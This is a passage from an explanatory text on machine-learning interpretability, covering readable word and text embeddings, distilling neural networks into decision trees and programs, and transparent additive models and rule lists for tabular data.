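The last term is needed because a coordinate could satisfy the second one by being 0.15 for every word, and it would then not distinguish any word from another. The value of z(1 − z) is about 0.13 when z is 0.15 and zero when z is 0 or 1, so the term pushes coordinates toward 0 or 1.

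Subramanian and colleagues ran the same intrusion test on the original vectors, sparse overcomplete vectors of 1,000 coordinates, and SPINE vectors. Workers chose among five words, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table shows the results alongside scores on four tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews, classifying questions by type, grouping the words in three-word noun phrases ("blood pressure" + "medicine"), and matching human similarity ratings (correlation times 100).

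| Vectors | Intruder found (%) | Sentiment (%) | Question type (%) | Noun phrases (%) | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0 | 71.4 | 82.8 | 73.1 | 66.8 |
| GloVe, overcomplete | 28.2 | 71.8 | 89.2 | 70.3 | 66.8 |
| GloVe, SPINE | 68.4 | 72.4 | 88.2 | 74.9 | 64.8 |
| word2vec | 26.1 | 73.5 | 88.4 | 78.1 | 68.4 |
| word2vec, overcomplete | 41.8 | 74.0 | 91.8 | 72.2 | 63.7 |
| word2vec, SPINE | 74.8 | 72.7 | 92.4 | 75.4 | 62.8 |

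Workers did little better than chance on the original coordinates, as expected from the rotation argument. The overcomplete vectors scored much lower here than the 71% in their own study, which tested only the coordinates with the highest variance, whereas Subramanian and colleagues sampled coordinates at random. Intrusion scores are therefore comparable only within one experiment.

SPINE's effect on performance depends on the starting vectors. With GloVe, it improved results on all six classification tasks, three of which involve sorting news articles, but lost two points on word similarity. With word2vec, it improved results on three tasks, worsened them on the other three, and lost nearly six points on similarity. With 2,000 or more coordinates, interpretability improved further, but Subramanian and colleagues report a severe loss of performance on the tasks. With 1,000 coordinates, most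 workers still missed the intruder, or disagreed about it, on more than a quarter of the coordinates.

### Choosing the meanings in advance

Sparse methods produce coordinates without names, so a person has to guess a name for each from its top words. A lexicon can supply the names instead. In *Non-distributional Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui and Dyer (2015) built word vectors from WordNet, FrameNet, Roget's Thesaurus and several other resources, without using text statistics. The vectors have 172,418 yes/no features, and a word has 34 of them on average. "Love" has a 1 for positive sentiment, for the colour pink, for being a noun of feeling and for being a verb. Every coordinate is labelled from the start, so no intrusion test is necessary.

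These vectors scored 56.6 on SimLex-999, against 43.6 for word2vec's skip-gram vectors, and 83.3% on noun phrases, against 80.1%. They were slightly worse on sentiment (79.4% against 81.5%) and much worse on WS-353 (44.6 against 65.6), a similarity test that also rewards mere association, about which dictionaries contain less information. Compressing the features to 300 unlabelled coordinates lowered the sentiment score by four points and the noun-phrase score by seven, so the readable version also performed better on these tasks. Words outside the lexicons have no vector.

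Şenel and colleagues combined a lexicon with text. They took 300 groups of words from Roget's Thesaurus, such as WARFARE and FOOD, and assigned one to each coordinate of a 300-number GloVe vector. They then added a cost to GloVe's training objective for every word in a group:

g(x) = ½e^(−2x) if x < 0.5, and 1/(4ex) otherwise,

where x is the word's value on its group's coordinate. The cost falls as x grows, quickly at first and then slowly, so training raises the value without letting it dominate the vector. It applies directly to only 16,242 of about 288,000 words. The rest follow through co-occurrence: "guerrilla" and "insurgency" rank high on WARFARE although neither is in the group.

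Şenel and colleagues report no loss on similarity, analogy or sentiment tests, but some coordinates picked up unrelated words. The top words for TASTE include "polish", "kraków" and "warsaw", presumably because "polish" in the sense of refinement and "Polish" the nationality are spelled the same in lower-case text. A label shows only what the designers intended a coordinate to mean, so somebody still has to check its top words.

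### Scales between opposites

*The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) uses an idea from psychology, where researchers measure a word's connotations by asking people to rate it on scales such as cold to hot. POLAR computes such ratings from trained word vectors. For each pair of opposites, it subtracts one word's vector from the other's to get a direction. It then writes every word's vector as a weighted sum of these directions, and the weights become the word's new coordinates.

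Suppose "hot" minus "cold" is (2, 0), "soft" minus "hard" is (1, 1), and "Alaska" is (−3, 1). Then Alaska = −2 × (2, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), so it scores −2 on the temperature scale, well towards "cold", and 1 on softness. Removing the softness scale changes the best-fit temperature score to −1.5. A POLAR coordinate therefore depends on which other scales are in the set, just as the weight on vaccination in Lipton's flu model depends on which other features are included.

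Mathew and colleagues used 1,468 pairs of antonyms, far more than the 300 original coordinates. Many combinations of the pairs then give the same word vector, and the formula (a pseudo-inverse) picks the one with the smallest coefficients. When the number of pairs is close to 300, the calculation becomes unstable and the coordinates are meaningless, so they left that range out of their results.

Embeddings transformed with POLAR lose little performance on most tasks. Analogy accuracy fell from 74.0% to 70.4% with word2vec and from 75.1% to 72.7% with GloVe, while sentiment accuracy rose by a point or less. On WS-353, the score rose from 0.646 to 0.733 with GloVe and fell from 0.700 to 0.643 with word2vec.

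In a test of whether the scales made sense, annotators chose the five most relevant of ten scales for each of 100 words. Five of the ten were POLAR's top scales for the word, and the other five came from the bottom of its ranking. The annotators' first choice was among POLAR's top five for 88% of words (chance would give 50%), but all five choices matched for only 9%. Annotators also disagreed with each other, sharing 2.4 of their five choices on average. The top scales for "phone" include mobile–stationary and ear–eye, which are sensible, but also fix–science and solo–symphonic. The labels of the last two are readable, but it is unclear what a phone's position on those scales means.

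*Word Equations* (2020) expresses words as weighted sums of other words and grammatical features. "Carbon" is 0.79 × nitrogen + 0.3 × fossil + 0.13 × wood, plus smaller and grammatical terms. The equation for "reefs" starts with related words (islands, rocks and oysters) but ends with a seemingly unrelated one, −0.0041 × witches.

### Yes/no questions as coordinates

Search engines and similar systems now use embeddings of whole sentences or documents, and language models have made it possible to label the coordinates of these embeddings in plain English. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024) introduced QA-Emb, in which each coordinate is a language model's answer to a yes/no question about the text. Embedding a text this way requires one call to the model per question, unless one trains a smaller model to answer all the questions at once.

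*A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) presented CQG-MBQA, which improves the choice of questions. It groups a large set of texts into clusters and asks a language model for questions whose answer is "yes" for texts in one cluster and "no" for texts in others. A trained model that needs little compute then answers the questions for each text. In the paper's example, "Apple is a technology company." gets a "yes" for being about AI and a "no" for sports and food, so its embedding is [1, 0, 0]. The "yes" for AI is doubtful, which shows how much the method depends on correct answers.

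*LDIR* (2025) uses example texts, called anchors, instead of questions. Each coordinate measures how closely a text is related to one anchor. The method picks anchors by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds the text farthest from those already chosen, so that a few anchors cover the space. The values are graded rather than yes or no. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* that people may interpret such values differently.

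Oda and colleagues arrange questions in four levels, from general to specific, by splitting each cluster into smaller ones. The table compares two of these levels with other methods on sentence similarity, clustering and retrieval (finding the right document for a query). All scores are out of 100. BM25 is a standard keyword method that ranks documents by the query words they contain, giving more weight to rare words.

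| Method | Readable coordinates | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE | no | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| OpenAI embeddings | no | 82.3 | 43.1 | 58.0 |
| BM25 | yes (words) | – | – | 43.2 |
| QA-Emb, with a trained answering model | yes | 65.2 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| CQG-MBQA, rerun by Oda and colleagues | yes | 79.3 | 38.2 | 30.9 |
| Level 4 (13,914 questions) | yes | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
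| Level 3 (3,462 questions) | yes | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |

On similarity and clustering, the best question-based embeddings are within three to seven points of the two opaque models. On retrieval, they score about 25 points below those models and also below BM25, whose coordinates are just words. The difference is largest on SciFact, a test of finding evidence for scientific claims, where BM25 scores 68.7 and the level-4 questions score 25.4. This is probably because such searches depend on the name of a particular gene or drug, and few of the questions are that specific.

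The scores for the opaque models come from the 2024 CQG-MBQA paper, so the gap to the best embedders of 2026 is probably wider than the table shows.

With thousands of questions, explaining why two texts are similar also takes a lot of reading, because a person has to look through every question answered "yes" for both texts. Oda and colleagues shorten this list by replacing specific questions with more general ones from the level above. An automatic check found that, for most pairs of levels, more than 67% of the specific questions imply their replacements, so the shorter list may mislead in a sizeable minority of cases. Oda and colleagues have not yet run a full study with human readers.

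Performance peaked when Oda and colleagues counted an answer as "yes" at any predicted probability above 30%, so a reader may see a "yes" where the answering model gave "no" a higher probability. The scores in the table use a threshold of 50%.

In CQG-MBQA and in Oda's version, a small network for each question predicts the answer from an ordinary opaque embedding of the text. A reader can check each answer against the text and see which answers two texts share, but the computation that produced the answers remains opaque.

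## Can a transparent model be trained to copy an opaque one?

One can train a transparent model to copy a whole opaque model, instead of making the opaque model's representations readable. Researchers call this distillation, or model extraction. The copy may be a list of if-then rules, a short program or, most often, a decision tree, which sends each case through a series of tests to a leaf that holds the prediction.

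Standard algorithms can grow a decision tree directly from data, but cases with known answers are scarce. Copying a trained network gives the tree more examples to learn from, because the network can label as many new inputs as needed.

### Growing a tree from a network's answers

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced the TREPAN algorithm, which needs a trained network and its training data but does not use the network's internals.

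1. The network labels the training examples, and these labels replace the true ones. The tree starts as a single leaf.
2. TREPAN picks the leaf where another test could raise fidelity the most. It scores each leaf as reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated share of cases that end up there. A leaf that receives 40% of cases and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10% and matches on half scores 0.05, so it goes first.
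3. If fewer than 1,000 training examples reach that leaf, TREPAN invents more. It draws a random value for each feature, following how often the values occur in the training data, and respects every test on the path from the root. The network labels these examples too.
4. TREPAN finds the single test that best separates the network's classes. It then tries to extend this to an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold".
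5. A new leaf stays a leaf if further invented examples show that nearly all its cases belong to one class. Growth ends when no leaf needs splitting or the tree has 15 tests.

Ordinary tree algorithms have fewer examples to work with after each split. One of the datasets describes 303 heart patients, so after four even splits each branch has only about 19, too few to choose the next test reliably. Inventing patients and using the network to label them solves this problem without requiring more real patients with known diagnoses.

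The table compares TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns from the true labels. All figures are percentages on test data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
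| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The copies beat the directly trained trees on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree used 10 tests, compared with 155 for C4.5's. Part of this gap arises because an m-of-n test combines several conditions, but when every condition is counted, TREPAN's total is still only 36, against 155 for C4.5.

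### Where should the new inputs come from?

TREPAN draws each feature separately, so some of its imaginary patients will have combinations of values that no real patient has. The tree may then use its few tests to imitate the network in cases that never arise. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) instead first fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs. This describes the data as overlapping clusters, each with its own average and spread for every feature. Drawing a cluster first and then the features from it preserves some relationships between features, for example that older patients tend to take more medication.

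The tree again starts as one leaf. For each leaf, the algorithm draws new inputs that satisfy the tests leading to it and labels them with the opaque model. It then looks for the test "feature i ≤ t" that most reduces the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p², where p is each class's share of the cases. A leaf with equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk patients has an impurity of 0.5. If a test divides it into two equal halves, one 90% high-risk and the other 90% low-risk, each half has an impurity of 0.18, so the gain, or reduction in impurity, is 0.32. The algorithm splits the leaf with the largest gain, weighted by how many cases reach it, and repeats until the tree has the chosen size.

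An older method, born-again trees, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the leaf in question. After ten even splits, only one draw in 1,024 reaches the leaf. Bastani and colleagues avoid this waste by drawing only inputs that reach it. The tests on the path to a leaf limit each feature to a range. Their program calculates how much of each cluster lies within those ranges, uses those amounts to choose a cluster, and then draws each feature from within its range.

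Their trees had higher fidelity than both born-again trees and trees from CART, another standard algorithm, on a diabetes task and a balancing task. They also beat CART on twelve other combinations of dataset and model, though often only slightly. On mountain car, a simple control problem, the tree chose the same action as the original 81.3% of the time, compared with 78.6% for CART.

Bastani and colleagues prove that with enough samples the extracted tree converges to the one that the same procedure would grow from infinite data. That tree may still differ from the opaque model, since a small tree may be unable to reproduce it. Convergence is also slow in practice. When they extracted ten trees from the diabetes model with 20,000 samples per test, pairs of trees shared an average of 67% of their tests, compared with 25% for born-again trees. Extracting a second tree may therefore give a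 noticeably different account of the same model.

### Nail fungus and diabetes

The diabetes model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used 384 features, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and age, to predict who was at high risk. In the extracted tree, patients over 50 with high cholesterol counted as low-risk if their records also listed an unrelated complaint such as a fungal infection of the nail. A physician knew of no medical reason for this, but suggested that people with such a diagnosis had at least seen a doctor in the past year, and that the doctor might have told them how to reduce their risk.

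The pattern was present in both the forest and the data, so it was not an artifact of the tree. It mattered because a clinic that relied on the forest might have withheld preventive care from patients who needed it. Ranking features by overall importance did not reveal the pattern, because none of the features involved was in the top 40. "Abdominal pain" had a slight positive correlation with high risk among all patients but a negative one among those over 50 with high cholesterol.

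Bastani and colleagues also tested whether people could read the trees. They gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning a tree with 31 nodes and a shorter rule list, both extracted from the forest. On a question about which parts of the model applied to patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list. It is easy to lose track of the fact that each rule in a list applies only if all the earlier ones failed. The students were unusually qualified, so doctors or patients might find both models harder to read.

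The forest itself was a poor predictor. Its F1 score was 0.24 out of 1. This score combines the share of flagged patients who are at risk with the share of at-risk patients who are flagged. A faithful copy of such a model is useful for finding the original's faults but not for deciding whom to treat.

### Why accuracy does not settle fidelity

Suppose two yes/no classifiers each get 90 of 100 cases right. They agree on all 100 if they get the same ten wrong, but on only 80 if they have no errors in common. In general, if two yes/no classifiers have accuracies a and b, the fraction of cases on which they agree is at least a + b − 1 and at most 1 − |a − b|.

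TREPAN's results include a real example. On promoters, the network was wrong on 9.4% of cases and the tree on 12.4%, and they disagreed on 14.3%. Both were therefore wrong on about 3.8%, which means the tree reproduced only 40% of the network's mistakes. Two classifiers with these accuracies and unrelated errors would agree on about 80.5% of cases, not far below the 85.7% that Craven and Shavlik measured. On heart disease, by the same calculation, the tree reproduced about 90% of the network's mistakes.

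Someone who only wants good predictions about promoters can use the tree instead of the network. But the tree is of little use for learning when the network will fail, even though its accuracy is within three points of the network's. Rudin has a related objection to using copies as explanations, which is that an imperfect copy must misdescribe the original somewhere.

### Soft decision trees

Tests on single features suit medical records but not images, where one pixel means very little. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, let every test use the whole image. Each node has a filter w, which assigns a weight to every pixel, and sends an image x to the right with probability

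p = σ(β(x · w + b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

b shifts the threshold, and β controls how sharp the decision is. If β is 1 and x · w + b is 2, the image goes right with a probability of 0.88. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. The probability of going right at each node varies smoothly with the filters, so gradient descent can adjust the whole tree at once, whereas TREPAN chooses one test at a time. A penalty during training pushes each node to send about half its cases each way. Without it, some nodes would send nearly everything to one side and stop learning.

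The tree predicts using the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. Averaging over all leaves would be slightly more accurate, but explaining a prediction would then involve every filter in the tree rather than just those on one path.

The next table compares the accuracy of the original network, a soft tree trained on the true labels, and a soft tree trained with the network's help. For the letters task, the original was an ensemble of networks. Frosst and Hinton give no network accuracy for Connect Four.

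| Task | Network | Tree from labels | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% |
| Connect Four, who wins from a given position | – | 78.63% | 80.60% |
| Letters, from numerical measurements | 95.9% | 78.0% | 81.0% |

On digits, the distilled tree learned from a mix of true labels and the network's probabilities. The probabilities contain more information than a label, such as that a particular 3 looks rather like an 8. Distillation closed about half the gap between tree and network, but the distilled tree made four times as many mistakes as the network. On letters, it closed only a sixth of the gap. Distillation also helps ordinary trees. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) reports that trees trained on a digit network's raw scores beat trees trained on the labels at every depth tried.

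Some of the filters are easy to interpret. One node that separates 3s from 8s responds to ink in the two places where a 3 would have to close up to become an 8. In the Connect Four tree, the top filter separates games played at the edges from those played in the centre. But the digit tree is eight levels deep and each filter has 784 weights, so checking one prediction by hand takes over 6,000 multiplications. In Lipton's terms, the tree is partly decomposable but not simulatable.

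*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) considers whether access to a network's internals would make it easier to copy. Finding a good decision tree from examples alone is computationally hard. If the network's internal vectors encode the tree's paths in a simple linear form, the paper's algorithm can extract the tree in polynomial time, which means the running time stays manageable as the problem grows. Whether real networks encode trees this way has to be tested, and for many tasks no small tree may exist.

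### Copying a controller

Copying is harder when the model controls something, because each action affects which situations come next. A tree trained on a skilled player's games has no examples of the positions its own mistakes lead to. The DAgger algorithm addresses this by letting the current tree play, recording the situations it reaches, labelling them with the network's choice of action and retraining the tree on all the data collected so far.

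Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, noticed that DAgger treats all disagreements alike. In the video game Pong, it hardly matters which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away, but a wrong move just before the ball arrives loses the point. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives each situation s the weight

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a and then following the network, and V(s) is the same quantity for the network's own choice. If the worst move costs 0.1 points in one situation and 10 in another, the second appears 100 times as often in the tree's training data.

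Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with a constructed example. One policy agrees with the network on almost every step but misses the move that leads to the reward, so it receives none. Another disagrees on a substantial share of the steps but receives nearly the maximum reward. In control tasks, a copy can therefore have high fidelity and still perform badly, much as a copy can match the original's accuracy without being faithful to it.

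VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. With fewer than 1,000 nodes, they perfectly played Pong, a simplified one-player version of Pong, and cart-pole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The Pong tree took the numerical positions of the ball and paddle as input rather than screen pixels.

These trees were meant to make mathematical proofs about the policy possible. In the simplified game, a tree's decisions and the ball's movements are both linear within each of a finite number of regions, so the claim "a ball that starts in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps" becomes a large set of linear inequalities. A standard solver can then search for a counterexample, and it found one in a tree that had played perfectly in tests. Lengthening the paddle slightly fixed the problem, though this changed the game rather than the policy.

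Such proofs require exact knowledge of how each action changes the environment. Bastani and colleagues lacked this for the real Pong, so they could only check that small disturbances don't change the tree's choice. For cart-pole, one of their proofs covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

A decision tree that a solver can check may still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER's trees for this, because people cannot carry out a deep tree's calculations themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are also larger than their performance requires.

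### Training a network that is easy to copy

If no small tree can copy a finished network, the network can be trained to be easier to copy. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to do this, called tree regularisation, in *Beyond Sparsity*. During training, they fit a decision tree to the network's current predictions and measure the average number of tests a case passes through. A penalty proportional to this number steers the network towards functions that a small tree can imitate.

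Gradient descent requires information about how a tiny change in each weight would affect the penalty, and growing a tree doesn't provide it. Wu and colleagues therefore train a small second network to predict the tree's average path length from the first network's weights, and use the second network's gradient. Their tests included records of patients with sepsis and HIV. The strength of the penalty sets the balance between the first network's accuracy and how easily a tree can copy it. That network still makes the predictions, so the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and its fidelity still has to be measured.

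### What happens on unfamiliar inputs

All the fidelity scores above come from test cases that resemble the training data, but people often want an explanation because they worry about cases that don't. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether simplified versions of a network still match the original on cases unlike the training data.

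They trained small transformers on a Dyck language, which consists of properly nested brackets such as ([]){}. The task was to predict the next symbol, and the score was the accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners. There were 20 types of bracket, and at most ten could be open at once. To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which the second of its two attention layers appeared to do. Friedman and colleagues simplified that layer in three ways:

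- They used singular value decomposition to reduce the layer's queries and keys from 32 dimensions to a handful.
- They grouped the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster.
- They made the layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it out. Unlike the other two simplifications, this "one-hot" attention doesn't depend on a sample of data.

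On new strings with familiar bracket patterns, a simplified model with only four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was almost perfect, but the four-dimensional version often made different predictions. Simplifying the model by clustering gave similar results. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. An eight-dimensional version failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

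The reduced vectors preserved coarse information, such as whether the number of open brackets is odd or even, but blurred the exact nesting depth. One possible reason is that the reduction dropped directions that matter only for deeper strings, since Friedman and colleagues computed it from training strings, which contain no deep nesting. A broader sample may not be enough to fix this, because some important features may be weak in every sample.

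One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on everything except deep nesting, where it did slightly better. The original sometimes gave the right position the highest score but still failed because it spread too much attention over other positions. Studying only the one-hot version would therefore lead someone to overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting.

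A more realistic test used larger models trained to predict the next character in Java functions, with one attention head simplified at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest drop came from simplifying a head that helps the model repeat a name used earlier in the function. When that head was reduced to 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Agreement did not clearly drop on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because the surrounding code also gives clues about which bracket comes next.

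These models were small, and Friedman and colleagues changed only one component at a time, leaving most of the original network in place. A decision tree replaces the whole network, and once a feature's value passes the tree's last threshold for it, more extreme values don't change the output. There is therefore no reason to expect trees to do better on unfamiliar inputs.

### Predicting unfamiliar behaviour from inside the network

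Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict such behaviour from the original network's attention. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of round brackets. Two rules fit the training data. One accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. Training included no strings on which the rules differ, such as ")(".

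Every model was at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the new kind, 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 3 rejected every string, as the nesting rule requires. A model from the first group and one from the second agree on none of the new strings, but by the formula above they must agree on at least 98% of familiar ones. A fidelity test on familiar strings therefore could not show which rule a copy had learned.

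Attention patterns on familiar strings were more informative. In some models, an attention head picked out positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, which breaks proper nesting. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% went on to reject most of the new strings, but only 68% of the models that rejected most of them had such a head. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turn English statements into questions, 76% of the models with a comparable head followed the grammatical rule, and 85% of the models that followed the rule had such a head.

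Part of this success may come from the training settings, because depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) strongly affect which rule a model learns. Li and colleagues also predicted the behaviour of models whose settings were absent from the data used to fit the predictor. The settings were nearly useless for this, but predictions based on the heads still ranked a nesting model above a non-nesting one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

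The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. Li and colleagues forced the attention to spread evenly over the string, which erases such patterns. This weakened the nesting rule in models with one type of head, as expected, but strengthened it in models with another type, so those heads had been weakening it. A pattern can therefore predict behaviour well without being part of a faithful explanation. The method also required knowing the two candidate rules in advance and having many similar models to compare, neither of which is usual in practice.

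### Extracting exact programs

Some networks have learned an algorithm simple enough to write down in full, so a copy can be right on every input. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system designed to recover such algorithms from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden vector at each step.

A network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit only has to store whether to carry a 1 between steps, so its hidden vectors may fall into two tight clusters. MIPS gives such clusters whole-number codes, here 0 and 1, and tabulates the next code and the output for each combination of code and input. With one carry and two digits, the table has eight rows. MIPS then searches for short formulas that fit the table and finds that the new carry is 1 when at least two of the three values are 1, and that the output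 is 1 when an odd number of them are. It writes these formulas as Python code.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved 30 when asked to write the programs directly, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. MIPS depends on the hidden vectors forming a regular pattern that whole numbers can describe. A network that recognises faces or writes prose probably has no such pattern, and perhaps no short program could do the same task.

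Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, want to make this kind of extraction the basis of AI safety. They propose using neural networks to discover how to do a task, extracting the result as code, proving that the code meets a written specification, and running the code instead of the network. The code could differ from the network in places, because the proof would be about the code. VIPER does the same on a very small scale, with a tree instead of code.

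The proposal needs programs that are competent and simple enough to verify, and MIPS has produced these only for short algorithmic tasks. The proposal also needs a precise specification of safe behaviour. "The ball never gets past the paddle" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody knows how to write one for "this assistant never helps to cause serious harm". Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to do much of the extraction and proof. That would help find the programs, and checking a finished proof is mechanical, but people would still have to decide whether the specification expresses what they want.

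## Does a transparent model predict less well on tabular data?

A transparent model can learn directly from the original data, as the seizure sheet did, instead of copying an opaque model. Researchers' debate over whether such models predict less well has focused mostly on tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is a named variable, such as age or income. The columns already have meanings, so a transparent model can use them as they are, which it could not do with pixels.

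### Where the idea of a trade-off came from

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman, the statistician who introduced random forests, made the best-known argument that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He wrote that most statisticians assumed a formula for how the data arose and then estimated its coefficients. He sided with a smaller group that treated the mechanism as unknown and judged models by their predictions. He gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and a random forest an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

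In 2016, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, included a chart of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in its call for proposals on explainable AI. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also asks whether it is fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, still includes such a chart, although its text says that the two goals are not necessarily in conflict.

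Rudin argues that a *necessary* trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, and a few counterexamples are enough to establish that. Her practical advice depends on a stronger claim, which needs evidence from many datasets: that complex classifiers and much simpler ones often don't differ significantly in performance on structured data with meaningful features. Rudin says she has yet to meet a high-stakes application that needs a fully opaque model, but she allows that one might exist.

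### Additive models

Much of the case rests on generalised additive models (GAMs), which give each variable its own curve and add up the heights. For a yes/no outcome with probability p, a GAM with pairwise terms is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

The left side is the log-odds of the outcome, β₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ is the curve for one variable. The last sum covers a few selected pairs of variables whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

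Suppose a model of this kind predicts whether a pneumonia patient will die. With made-up numbers, one patient's prediction might add up as follows.

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 |
| Age 72 | +0.5 |
| Fast breathing | +0.4 |
| Asthma | −0.3 |
| Age 72 together with fast breathing | +0.1 |
| Total | −1.5 |

The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^1.5), or about 18%.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used program for fitting such models, builds the curves in small steps. It starts with every curve flat. For the first variable, it fits a tiny decision tree that can split only on that variable to predict the remaining errors. It multiplies the tree's output by a small number, such as 0.01, and adds the result to the variable's curve. It then repeats this for each of the other variables, and cycles through them all thousands of times. Because the steps are so small,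 the model tends to divide an effect between two correlated variables, whereas with large steps it would assign nearly all of the effect to the first. The program then freezes the curves, looks for the pairs of variables that would reduce the remaining error most, and fits those in the same way.

All the trees that split on age add up to a single step-shaped curve for age, so thousands of trees can be shown as one graph per variable and one heat map per pair. In Lipton's terms, the result is decomposable, but it is simulatable only if there are few terms. An EBM with 50 curves and 20 heat maps takes a long time to read. Another weakness, shared with the weights of a linear model, is that the shape of each curve depends on which other variables are in the model.

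An additive model, even with pair terms, cannot represent effects that involve three or more variables at once. Suppose an alarm sounds when an odd number of three switches are on, and each switch is on half the time. Knowing the position of one or two switches does not help predict the alarm, so the fitted curves and pair terms are all flat, and the model predicts 50% for every case. A decision tree with eight leaves gets every case right and is easy to read. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states that GAMs lose performance on datasets dominated by such high-order interactions. How common these interactions are in real tables has to be measured.

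### Pneumonia and asthma

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-learning program trained on the same records had learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home. The network had probably learned the same thing, and nobody could tell what else it had learned, so the researchers decided not to use it on patients.

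In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues compared models that predict a patient's risk of death, using records of 14,199 patients and 46 variables. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. Logistic regression scored 0.843, a random forest 0.846, boosted trees 0.849, an additive model 0.854 and an additive model with pairwise terms 0.858. Boosted trees are a long series of small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. The transparent additive models therefore did at least as well as the opaque random forest and boosted trees, although the differences are small and come from a single dataset.

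The additive model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but as a separate term that a doctor could see and set to zero. In the made-up example above, this raises the patient's predicted risk from 18% to 23%. Removing the asthma column before training would be less reliable, because the model could assign the effect to correlated columns, such as those for other lung conditions.

Correcting the asthma term makes the model less accurate on the hospital's records, because patients with asthma did die less often in those records. The correction is still right, because the model is meant to help decide who gets the treatment that lowered those patients' death rate. A hospital therefore cannot choose between two models on test accuracy alone, even when the test data are representative of its past patients.

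### Rule lists and recidivism

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. The CORELS algorithm produced one from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person will be arrested again within two years. Rudin reports that the list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

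CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

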